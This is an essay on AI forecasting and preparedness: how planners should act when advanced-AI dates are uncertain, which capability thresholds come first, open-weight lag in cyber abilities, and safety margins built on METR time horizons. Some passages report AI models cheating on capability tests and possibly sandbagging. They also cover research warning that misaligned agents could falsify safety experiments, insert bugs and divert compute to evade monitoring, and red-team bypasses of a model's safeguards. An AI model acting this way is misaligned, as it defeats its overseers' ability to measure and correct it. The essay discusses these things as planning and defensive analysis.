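Transparency rules cost little, and they help governments whether AI advances quickly or slowly. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) brought together two groups with opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual changes like those from earlier technologies. Both groups still want developers to be more transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to build the capacity to track AI.

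A research funder can divide money among projects suited to different dates, so a small change in the forecast usually calls for only a small change in the mix. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled a funder who was unsure whether the median date for advanced AI was 2027 or 2039. Changing the weight on either view by less than 10 percentage points brought almost no benefit. Switching from near-certainty in the later median to near-certainty in the earlier one could raise the modelled chance of a good outcome by about 40% in relative terms, and the opposite switch could raise it by about 20%.

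Cook guessed many of the model's inputs, so the percentages are rough. But by the model's estimates, funders were also spending too slowly even for the later date, and fixing that would have helped about as much as the largest correction to their forecasts. A funder in that position should speed up spending before commissioning another forecast.

The decision to start a long construction project is sensitive to the date if the project is expensive, and an earlier date can be a reason not to build. The five-year measure in the running example, with a working life of six or seven years, had roughly a 20% chance of being in use at the crossing on Kokotajlo's March figures and 30% on Ord's. If it cost 25 units instead of 5, it would be worth building only on Ord's forecast, because Kokotajlo's earlier forecast makes it too likely that the crossing comes before the building opens.

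The case for projects that take decades also depends on the long-range forecast. One advocate of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, reports that funders have declined to fund the field because they expect advanced AI too soon. Suppose such a project pays off after 20 years, and only if advanced AI has not arrived by then. A 90% chance of advanced AI within that time leaves the project with 10% of its expected value, while a 40% chance leaves it with 60%, six times as much.

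### Greenblatt on very short timelines

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks most disputes about dates matter less than people assume. In Greenblatt's view, a median forecast of 15 years calls for much the same action as one of 6 years, but strategy should change substantially if the chance that AI fully automates AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, agrees that large jumps in the chance of upheaval within a few years matter much more than precise dates.

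The sensitivity test supports the second half of this view. A rise in the probability from 20% to 50% would reverse the decision on the 40-unit measure and make measures that take five years less attractive than ones that take months. The first half is harder to apply, because a forecaster whose median is 6 years away will usually give a higher chance of a crossing within three years than one with a later median. The gap between the medians may not matter much in itself, but it often reflects a disagreement about the near-term chance, which does matter to the decision.

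Greenblatt would argue hard about dates when the chance of full automation within two years seems to be above 25%. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, which gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive before 2028, imply that the world has reached that point. Greenblatt makes an exception for people who expect a single breakthrough to bring sudden, rapid progress. They might not see a probability that high until it is too late, so they should argue for preparation without relying on dates.

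### Whether a pause depends on the date

A major drawback of pausing frontier AI development is that people go without the benefits of new AI until the pause ends. If those benefits are large, the break-even probability is high, and some credible forecasts may well be above it and others below.

In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025), who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, disagrees that the date matters. Elmore argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. In Elmore's view, a pause would work in many scenarios, including ones in which AI advances faster than expected, because the case for it does not depend on exactly how capable today's models are. Elmore has also seen people abandon promising projects that would have peaked around 2029, then spend months looking for quicker but worse ones. They treated the median date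 as a deadline and ignored both the work they could do before it and the chance that AI would arrive later.

Elmore's position is consistent with the sensitivity test if one accepts the premise that catastrophe was already too likely and too close by 2023. Every credible forecast is then above the break-even probability, so a more precise date would not change the decision. Someone who thinks a pause would be very costly, or would prevent little of the danger, has a higher break-even probability and more reason to care about the date. The disagreement is therefore largely about C and L. Campaigning for a pause also costs far less than pausing, so a person could support the campaign now and still want better evidence before halting development.

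David Manheim, replying to Elmore, similarly argues that a society facing 90% unemployment or an existential risk needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. He may be right about the policies, but not about their timing. A comprehensive law that takes six years to become enforceable would be ready within seven years but not within five, so a government with five years would need a quicker substitute.

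Trevor Levin, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, replied that narrower forecasts would help even PauseAI. They would show how likely the current US administration is to make the most important decisions about AI, and so whom campaigners should try to persuade. According to another reply, the more likely transformative AI is before January 2029, the more useful it is to specialise in working with Republicans. If it is likely to come later, expertise in Democratic politics may be just as valuable.

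Campaigners also disagree about when to push for a pause. According to another reply, the researcher Carl Shulman has argued that demanding one too early could ruin the chance of getting it later, when AI is improving extremely fast. Elmore thinks nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that people will respond better to a warning event if they have already heard of a pause. A supporter added that political success tends to increase influence instead of using it up. Even if Shulman is right, campaigners may not need a forecast, because they could wait until they see AI improving that fast.

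### Careers and leverage

Elmore accepts that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about dates. A person can't easily split the next two years between studying and working the way a funder can split money.

In June 2026 Levin, in *Timelines to what?*, used this kind of choice to argue that people should weight each period by how many important decisions it will contain and how much their own work could affect them. In the example, someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, but not after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, taking the degree and skipping it would be equally good, because five years at 1.4 times the effect equals seven ordinary years.

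Levin then replaced the arrival date with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions. These decisions come later, on average, than the automation of AI research, because people will still have to decide how to use what AI can do. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Up to the end of 2036, the degree scores 63 (1.4 × (25 + 20)), slightly more than the 60 (15 + 25 + 20) for going straight to work.

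Accounting for leverage, the difference one person's work can make, reverses this result. Levin argues that work aimed at early scenarios has more leverage, because fewer people are addressing the problem and it is clearer which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. Levin therefore multiplied the share before 2029 by three and divided the share after 2036 by three. Rescaled to total 100%, the four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With these shares, going straight to work scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

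Levin took the multipliers from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question and warns that they may be totally wrong, but the choice depends heavily on them. Using Greenblatt's shares, the choice is a tie if work before 2029 has only 1.2 times the usual leverage, and a higher multiplier favors skipping the degree. With a multiplier of three, the date matters much less, because the share before 2029 would have to fall from 15% to below 6% for the degree to become the better choice, if the shares for 2029–2036 stayed the same.

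Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, disputes the assumption that early scenarios deserve extra weight. If automated AI research comes later, people have more time to build up money, staff and understanding. The note estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because power would be less likely to end up with very few people. A person would therefore need to reduce takeover risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the early scenario to have the same impact.

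Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that condition. Funders probably don't, since they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. Levin's prospective student is a less clear case, because the student could start immediately but has little experience.

### Using risk estimates when the date was wrong

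Some estimates stay useful even if the forecast date is wrong. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios in which large language models (LLMs) had gained particular abilities.

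In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to happen only after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. A government that used the predicted date to schedule its preparations would have been years late. The error in the date did not make the 1.5% estimate obsolete, because that estimate was conditional on AI reaching that level.

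The study also estimated the effect of safeguards in a more demanding scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA had to screen their customers and orders. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. If the scenario had only a 20% chance of occurring, the safeguards would still prevent an average of at least 170 deaths a year. A government can compare those figures with the cost of the safeguards without knowing the date. However, the 0.4% estimate would be too low if anyone could download an equally capable model.

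These risk estimates are opinions and may be wrong too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with LLMs to complete the three main tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These forecasters overestimated how much mid-2025 models would help in the laboratory, whereas a different group, in the earlier survey, had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test.

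After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said their median estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. A government can therefore decide in advance what it would do after such a result, whenever it comes.

The forecasters disagreed much more about the size of the risk than these medians suggest. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so a planner should vary the loss as well as the date in the sensitivity test. If safeguards reduced the risk by only a tenth as much as the median expert thought, they would still prevent an average of at least 85 deaths a year in the influenza scenario. The planner can check whether that would justify their cost.

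## Using the order of thresholds when their dates are unknown

Many preparations depend on which of two thresholds AI crosses first. A planner can sometimes be confident about the order without knowing either date, because whatever delays one crossing often delays the other.

### Why the order can be clearer than the dates

Suppose two thresholds, A and B, both depend on how fast computing power grows. Nobody knows that rate, so both dates are very uncertain, but the gap from A to B averages 1.5 years, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1 year. B comes first only if the gap is negative, which is more than 1.5 standard deviations below its average. If the gap follows a bell curve, the chance that A comes first is therefore about 93%. The calculation doesn't use the date of A, so the order would be just as certain whether forecasters were unsure of that date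 by 5 years or by 50.

If the dates are instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the standard deviation of the gap is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 years. The average gap of 1.5 years is only 0.21 of that, so the probability that the thresholds arrive in the expected order is Φ(0.21), or about 58%.

Most real pairs of thresholds lie between these cases. If σ is the standard deviation of each date and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the gap is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With σ at 5 years and an average gap of 1.5 years, this gives:

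| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 years | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 62% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 75% |
| 0.98 | 1 year | 93% |

Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a one in four chance of getting the order wrong, so a planner needs more than a general sense that both thresholds depend on AI progress. A planner can be most confident of the order when one ability requires the other. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of telescopes, which people could not build until they had learned to make clear glass. Similarly, an AI system that can complete a month-long research project can presumably complete a day-long one.

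If A comes first, which has a 93% chance, it also gives warning of B. In that case, there is an 84% chance that at least six months separate the two crossings, a 31% chance of at least two years, and almost no chance of five. A planner who notices A when it happens could wait until then to start a six-month task, with a 16% risk of running out of time. A measure that takes five years would have to start long before A.

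### Strong security and automated AI research

Companies would like to reach Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, before AI automates their research. Reaching that level depends largely on chips, buildings and vetted staff, while automating research depends on AI progress. Suppose that at the current pace, the security is 3 years away and automated research is 4.5 years away. If AI progress doubles in speed and construction doesn't, automated research will arrive in 2.25 years, nine months before the security is ready.

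In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Dean (2025) also expected automated research to come first, despite assuming much faster security work than the Institute for Security and Technology did. In the scenario, China steals the leading US model in early 2027, and a top-priority government effort then takes about 12 months to raise model-weight protection from the third security level to the fifth. By December 2027, the leading company's best model can speed up AI research a thousandfold. Protection for research ideas reaches the top level only in 2028.

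Other specialists expect preparation alone to take two to four years, well over twelve months, so the security would probably arrive even later. A planner can therefore be fairly confident of the unfavourable order while unsure of both dates.

### Automated AI research as a deadline

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes strong AI research ability as a "natural deadline" for other safeguards. Its argument, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, is that competition will push companies to hand more research to AI agents, so people will understand less about how new models are made. If the agents also speed up progress, dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons design may appear faster than developers can test for them or governments can respond. Theft also becomes more serious, because a thief could use a stolen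 model to build better ones without hiring a team of researchers.

One proposal divides the deadline into two thresholds. A company reaches the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power without permission.

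At the second threshold, agents could quickly improve AI to the point where it could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. "Quickly" means within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, companies should be promptly telling their governments about new catastrophic risks and be able to stop well-funded attackers from stealing critical software. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether anyone will cross this threshold. The two thresholds could also coincide, in which case the more demanding security would be due at the same time as everything else.

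A planner who accepts this argument can count back from the expected date of automated research, without separate forecasts for AI that can design weapons and AI that can attack power grids. Clymer and colleagues think most of the safeguards take more than two years to prepare, so a company that wants them ready by the start of 2029 would have to begin now.

However, some dangers arrive before AI research is automated. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Seven months later, the company still judged that its newest released model fell short of its threshold for automated AI research. Anyone who had planned to have cyber defences ready only by that threshold would have been late. A planner should treat the automated research threshold as the latest acceptable deadline for a safeguard, and set an earlier one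 for any danger that could come first.

### Useful safety research and dangerous autonomy

AI could also help to solve safety problems, ideally before it can act dangerously without human control. Both abilities draw on the same skills, such as designing experiments, writing code and working for long periods without help. The dates when AI gains these two abilities are therefore closely correlated, but they may be close together. If useful safety research comes three months earlier on average and the standard deviation of the gap is one year, it has only a 60% chance of coming first.

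A model that can do the research might also do it dishonestly. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with misaligned goals could falsify the results of safety experiments, insert bugs into code, or fail to report harmful behaviour when developers use them to evaluate other models. The agents could also divert computing power from approved experiments to look for ways around monitoring. Clymer and colleagues therefore argue that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

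AI will probably become usable for safety research at different times in different areas, and sooner in red-teaming, where results are easy to check, than in alignment. A company that expects AI to solve alignment before the solution is needed is therefore relying on an order that nobody has good grounds to predict.

### Changing the order on purpose

Differential technology development is the attempt to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues compare it to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change, and suggest that governments and philanthropists could use it when choosing which research to fund.

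Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important ability that technology makes possible. If that is true, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the order of inventions still matters. For example, there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the Americas.

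A funder can speed up three kinds of technology: safety technologies that make a dangerous one less harmful, defences against it, and substitutes that remove the need for it. Slowing the dangerous technology is harder. In Sandberg's review of past bans, the successful ones mostly involved large and visible infrastructure, little demand or a single body that could enforce the decision. Bans tended to fail when people badly wanted the technology and could develop it cheaply and in secret. The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s failed largely because code is easy to copy. Frontier AI has features of both groups, since training takes huge data centres but demand is intense. Published model weights are as easy to copy as encryption code, so restrictions are much more likely to work before a model's weights are released.

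If two crossings are equally likely to come first, bringing the protective one forward by a year helps more when the gap between their dates is less uncertain. It raises the protective crossing's chance of coming first to 84% when the gap has a standard deviation of 1 year, but only to 56% when the standard deviation is 7.1 years. An extra year of progress on AI safety research could therefore greatly affect whether it comes before dangerous autonomy, because those dates are probably close together and closely linked.

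Critics doubt that defence can keep up with every threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that faster defensive work could avoid some risks, but is pessimistic about relying on it, because the defences would have to block every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Biology is the hardest case. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a cure takes a long time to develop, while a pathogen multiplies by itself. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein-predicting model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Having the better AI first isn't enough for biological threats, so planners should compare the date when the dangerous ability arrives with the date when a vaccine or treatment is ready for use.

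### The delay before an ability spreads

In cybersecurity, leading companies' closed models, which outsiders can use only through services the companies control, have consistently gained the most advanced abilities before open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls this delay "a preparation time" for defenders. The delay matters because users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it.

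*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding the first publicly available closed model that had reached the same score. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the delay grew because it increases by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

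In cybersecurity the delay was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table lists these results with earlier ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from AISI, and from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested GLM-5.3's predecessor.

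| Source | Date | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

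CAISI found a shorter delay in cybersecurity than overall, but in the latest figures the cybersecurity delay is longer. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have shortened the cybersecurity delay since October. A cautious planner would assume a delay of about three months in either field.

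Defenders may have longer than these figures imply if a company gives them a model before its public release. Even so, the delay is far too short to build secure facilities or pass a law. It is long enough for work that takes weeks or a few months, such as repairing software or activating a safeguard that is already built.

### Using the delay in cybersecurity

Anthropic deliberately used the delay by giving Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 followed in August with similarly strong abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai had also tried to lengthen the delay. It held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners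 access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A model that finds flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters most that fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built web pages that could steal visitors' files. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

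The most recent attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about $100,000 on computing. Both browsers now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to deploy. That advice is harder to follow for critical infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that software there sometimes goes unrepaired for years or decades because the system can't stop running or the developer has gone out of business. A few months' head start does little to protect those systems.

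AI researcher Nathan Lambert questions how much the delay mattered. In early autumn, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April, since GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by that view but admits to being nervous about it. The lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about an April release, because by August defenders had had months to find and repair flaws.

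### Uneven abilities and faster progress

Open-weight models can trail closed models on average without trailing in every ability. Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was well behind on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A planner who assumed that open-weight models trail in every ability would have had the order wrong for finding vulnerabilities, so it is safer to track the specific ability that a safeguard has to counter.

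Faster progress can shorten a gap without changing the order. If everything that leads to A and B happens twice as fast, the average gap falls from 1.5 years to nine months and its standard deviation from 1 year to six months. A still has a 93% chance of coming first, but the chance of at least a year between them falls from 69% to 31%. The delay in cybersecurity can shrink too. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models.

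*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues the opposite, that faster progress can favour defenders. In its model, small organisations gain each ability a fixed T years after large ones. If abilities grow at a yearly rate g, large organisations are (1 + g)^T times as capable as small ones. With a six-month delay, they are 1.4 times as capable if abilities double each year, and twice as capable if abilities quadruple.

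That conclusion holds only if the delay stays fixed while progress speeds up. Even then, it helps only where a better model can make up for lost time, as it may when defenders are searching for flaws. But a hospital that needs five months to update its equipment will be exposed if the delay falls to four, however good the defenders' model is.

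## Setting a safety margin below a threshold

A safeguard tied to a trigger still has to be working before a model crosses the threshold. If the trigger is a test showing that a model has reached the threshold, the dangerous ability already exists while the safeguard may be months away. The developer therefore has to act while the model is less capable, leaving a safety margin below the threshold.

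### Calculating the margin

The margin has to cover how much AI improves between one test and the next, because a model may pass the action level the day after a test. It also has to cover the improvement during the lead time, and any ability that the test failed to detect. If ability grows exponentially:

Doublings needed = (time between tests + lead time) ÷ doubling time + allowance for measurement error

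Two raised to that power gives the margin as a factor. The developer should act at the threshold divided by that factor.

METR's time horizon gives one estimate of the doubling time. Its main version is the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If the test interval and lead time add up to 12 months, a horizon that doubles every 7 months will grow by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) before the safeguard is ready, and one that doubles every 105 days will grow by a factor of about 11.

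The seven-month doubling time is METR's original estimate for models from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October gave 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

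| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original estimate | 3.3 times |
| 158 days | Slow end of the current interval | 5 times |
| 129 days | Current estimate, models since 2023 | 7 times |
| 105 days | Close to the fast end of the interval | 11 times |
| 89 days | January estimate, models since 2024 | 17 times |

Even the current estimate may understate the pace of progress, because it includes no model released after April 2026. METR's later assessment found that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Doubling the pace would halve the doubling time from 129 days and square the 12-month margin, raising it from a factor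 of 7 to about 50. At 1.4 times the pace, the factor would be about 16.

The formula also relies on steady growth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant abilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its safety argument. A margin based on past doubling times could be too small to cover such a jump.

### How lead time changes the action level

Suppose a threshold corresponds to a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Suppose also that the developer tests every three months, the horizon doubles every 129 days, and the true horizon may be twice the measured one. For different lead times, the table shows the horizon at which the developer would have to act and the first model measured by METR to reach it.

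| Lead time | Margin | Action level | First measured model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 times | 42 hours | None |
| 6 months | 9 times | 18 hours | None |
| 9 months | 14 times | 11 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| 20 months | 86 times | 1.9 hours | o3, April 2025 |
| 5 years | 59,000 times | 10 seconds | GPT-4 or earlier, by March 2023 |

With a nine-month lead time, a developer who still relied on the seven-month doubling time would have set the action level at 24 hours instead of 11. At that level, neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured at about 17 hours, would have triggered the safeguard.

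The last row shows why a capability trigger can't be used to start a five-year measure. Nobody would have begun building secure facilities because a model could do ten seconds of human work. Work on such measures has to start based on a probability forecast, and the margin then only needs to cover the time it takes to activate them. Security Level 5, for example, should take up to six months to activate once the chips and buildings are ready, which puts it in the second row.

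Short lead times also create a measurement problem. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tests are unreliable above 16 hours, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. A developer using those tests could not reliably tell when a model had reached 18 or 42 hours. Until longer tests exist, it has to act earlier than the formula requires or find another measure. The lead time should also include METR's process, which takes at least one to two weeks.

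Governments and other outsiders need a wider margin than developers, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Metavert reports that in early 2026 METR thought the best internal models probably had time horizons of at least 16 hours, while the best public models had about 12.

### Allowing for measurement error

Fisheries scientists have a standard way to set this part of the margin. For each stock, they estimate a limit, the amount of spawning fish below which the stock may struggle to replace itself. They can't count the fish exactly, so they also set a higher precautionary level:

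Precautionary level = limit × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the natural logarithm of the stock estimate. When σ is 0.2, a common default, the precautionary level is about 1.4 times the limit. A stock estimated to be exactly at the precautionary level then has a 5% chance of being below the limit, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average.

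An AI developer wants to stay below a threshold instead of above one, so the same rule means dividing the threshold by exp(1.645σ). The errors are much larger for AI capabilities than for fish stocks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval extending to 729 minutes. That implies a σ of about 0.42 and a factor of 2, the allowance used in the table above. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval extending to almost 61 hours, which implies a σ of about 0.83 and a factor of almost 4.

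These intervals leave out some errors. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

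An error that affects every model equally does little harm if the developer defines the threshold by the same tests, because the error shifts the threshold by the same amount. The error matters more when the threshold describes a real-world capability, such as replacing a team of researchers, and the developer has to guess which horizon corresponds to it.

The same multiple of time horizon may represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so a tenfold margin in that range could disappear quickly. Difficulty rises more steadily with length for longer tasks, which are the ones that matter for today's models.

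Cheating by a model can make the measurement error too large for any practical safety margin to cover. In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap that represents more than a year and a half of progress at the current doubling time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

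### The elicitation gap

A test shows only what a model did with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it. The elicitation gap is the further ability that better prompting, tools or more training would reveal. Random errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but weak elicitation always makes it look less capable.

METR measured a small part of this gap when it changed the software through which models use tools and carry out tasks. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly higher with the old software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes instead of 6.0, and o3's was 94 minutes instead of 78. A developer that had tested only with the new software could have underestimated GPT-4o's horizon on these tasks by a factor of 1.5, although the differences almost disappeared on METR's newer set of tasks. The comparison did not measure the effect of additional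 training, which could reveal more capability.

Repeated attempts can also reveal ability. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a user who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying would help. Even so, a developer worried about misuse should test with as many attempts as an attacker could make, provided the attacker could recognise a success.

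The gap can widen after a test, as users invent new tools and methods. It is also hard to close if a model deliberately performs badly, because better prompts may not help. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Developers can estimate part of the gap by asking a separate team to improve on the first test result. If the second team doubles the measured horizon, the developer should add at least one doubling to the margin. METR compared twelve frontier safety policies and found that only seven covered elicitation, while nine covered how often to test.

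### Margins in company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set its safety margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and use 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example rate Anthropic uses in its current policy, the sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. Tests every three months would leave almost seven months for safeguards. Anthropic took 20 months to put its ASL-3 safeguards in place, so the buffer would probably not have been enough unless much of the work was already done.

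Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. It instead required evidence that a model was far enough from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the model's abilities. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones.

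Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, from July, has no numerical buffer and no testing interval based on effective compute. Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or significantly riskier. At the current doubling time, time horizons would grow 2.7-fold during a six-month gap between tests.

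The threshold for automated AI research keeps part of the old margin. One of Anthropic's conditions for treating it as met is that the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. This allows action before the doubling happens, but only if Anthropic forecasts it correctly and is willing to declare it. METR examined Anthropic's August risk report before the company made that declaration in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold, which should happen while the risk is still low.

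Google DeepMind's policy comes closest to the formula. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Its 2025 framework sets a lower "alert threshold" for early warning tests, meant to show when a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The first version, in 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Google DeepMind later removed those numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how much time an alert would give.

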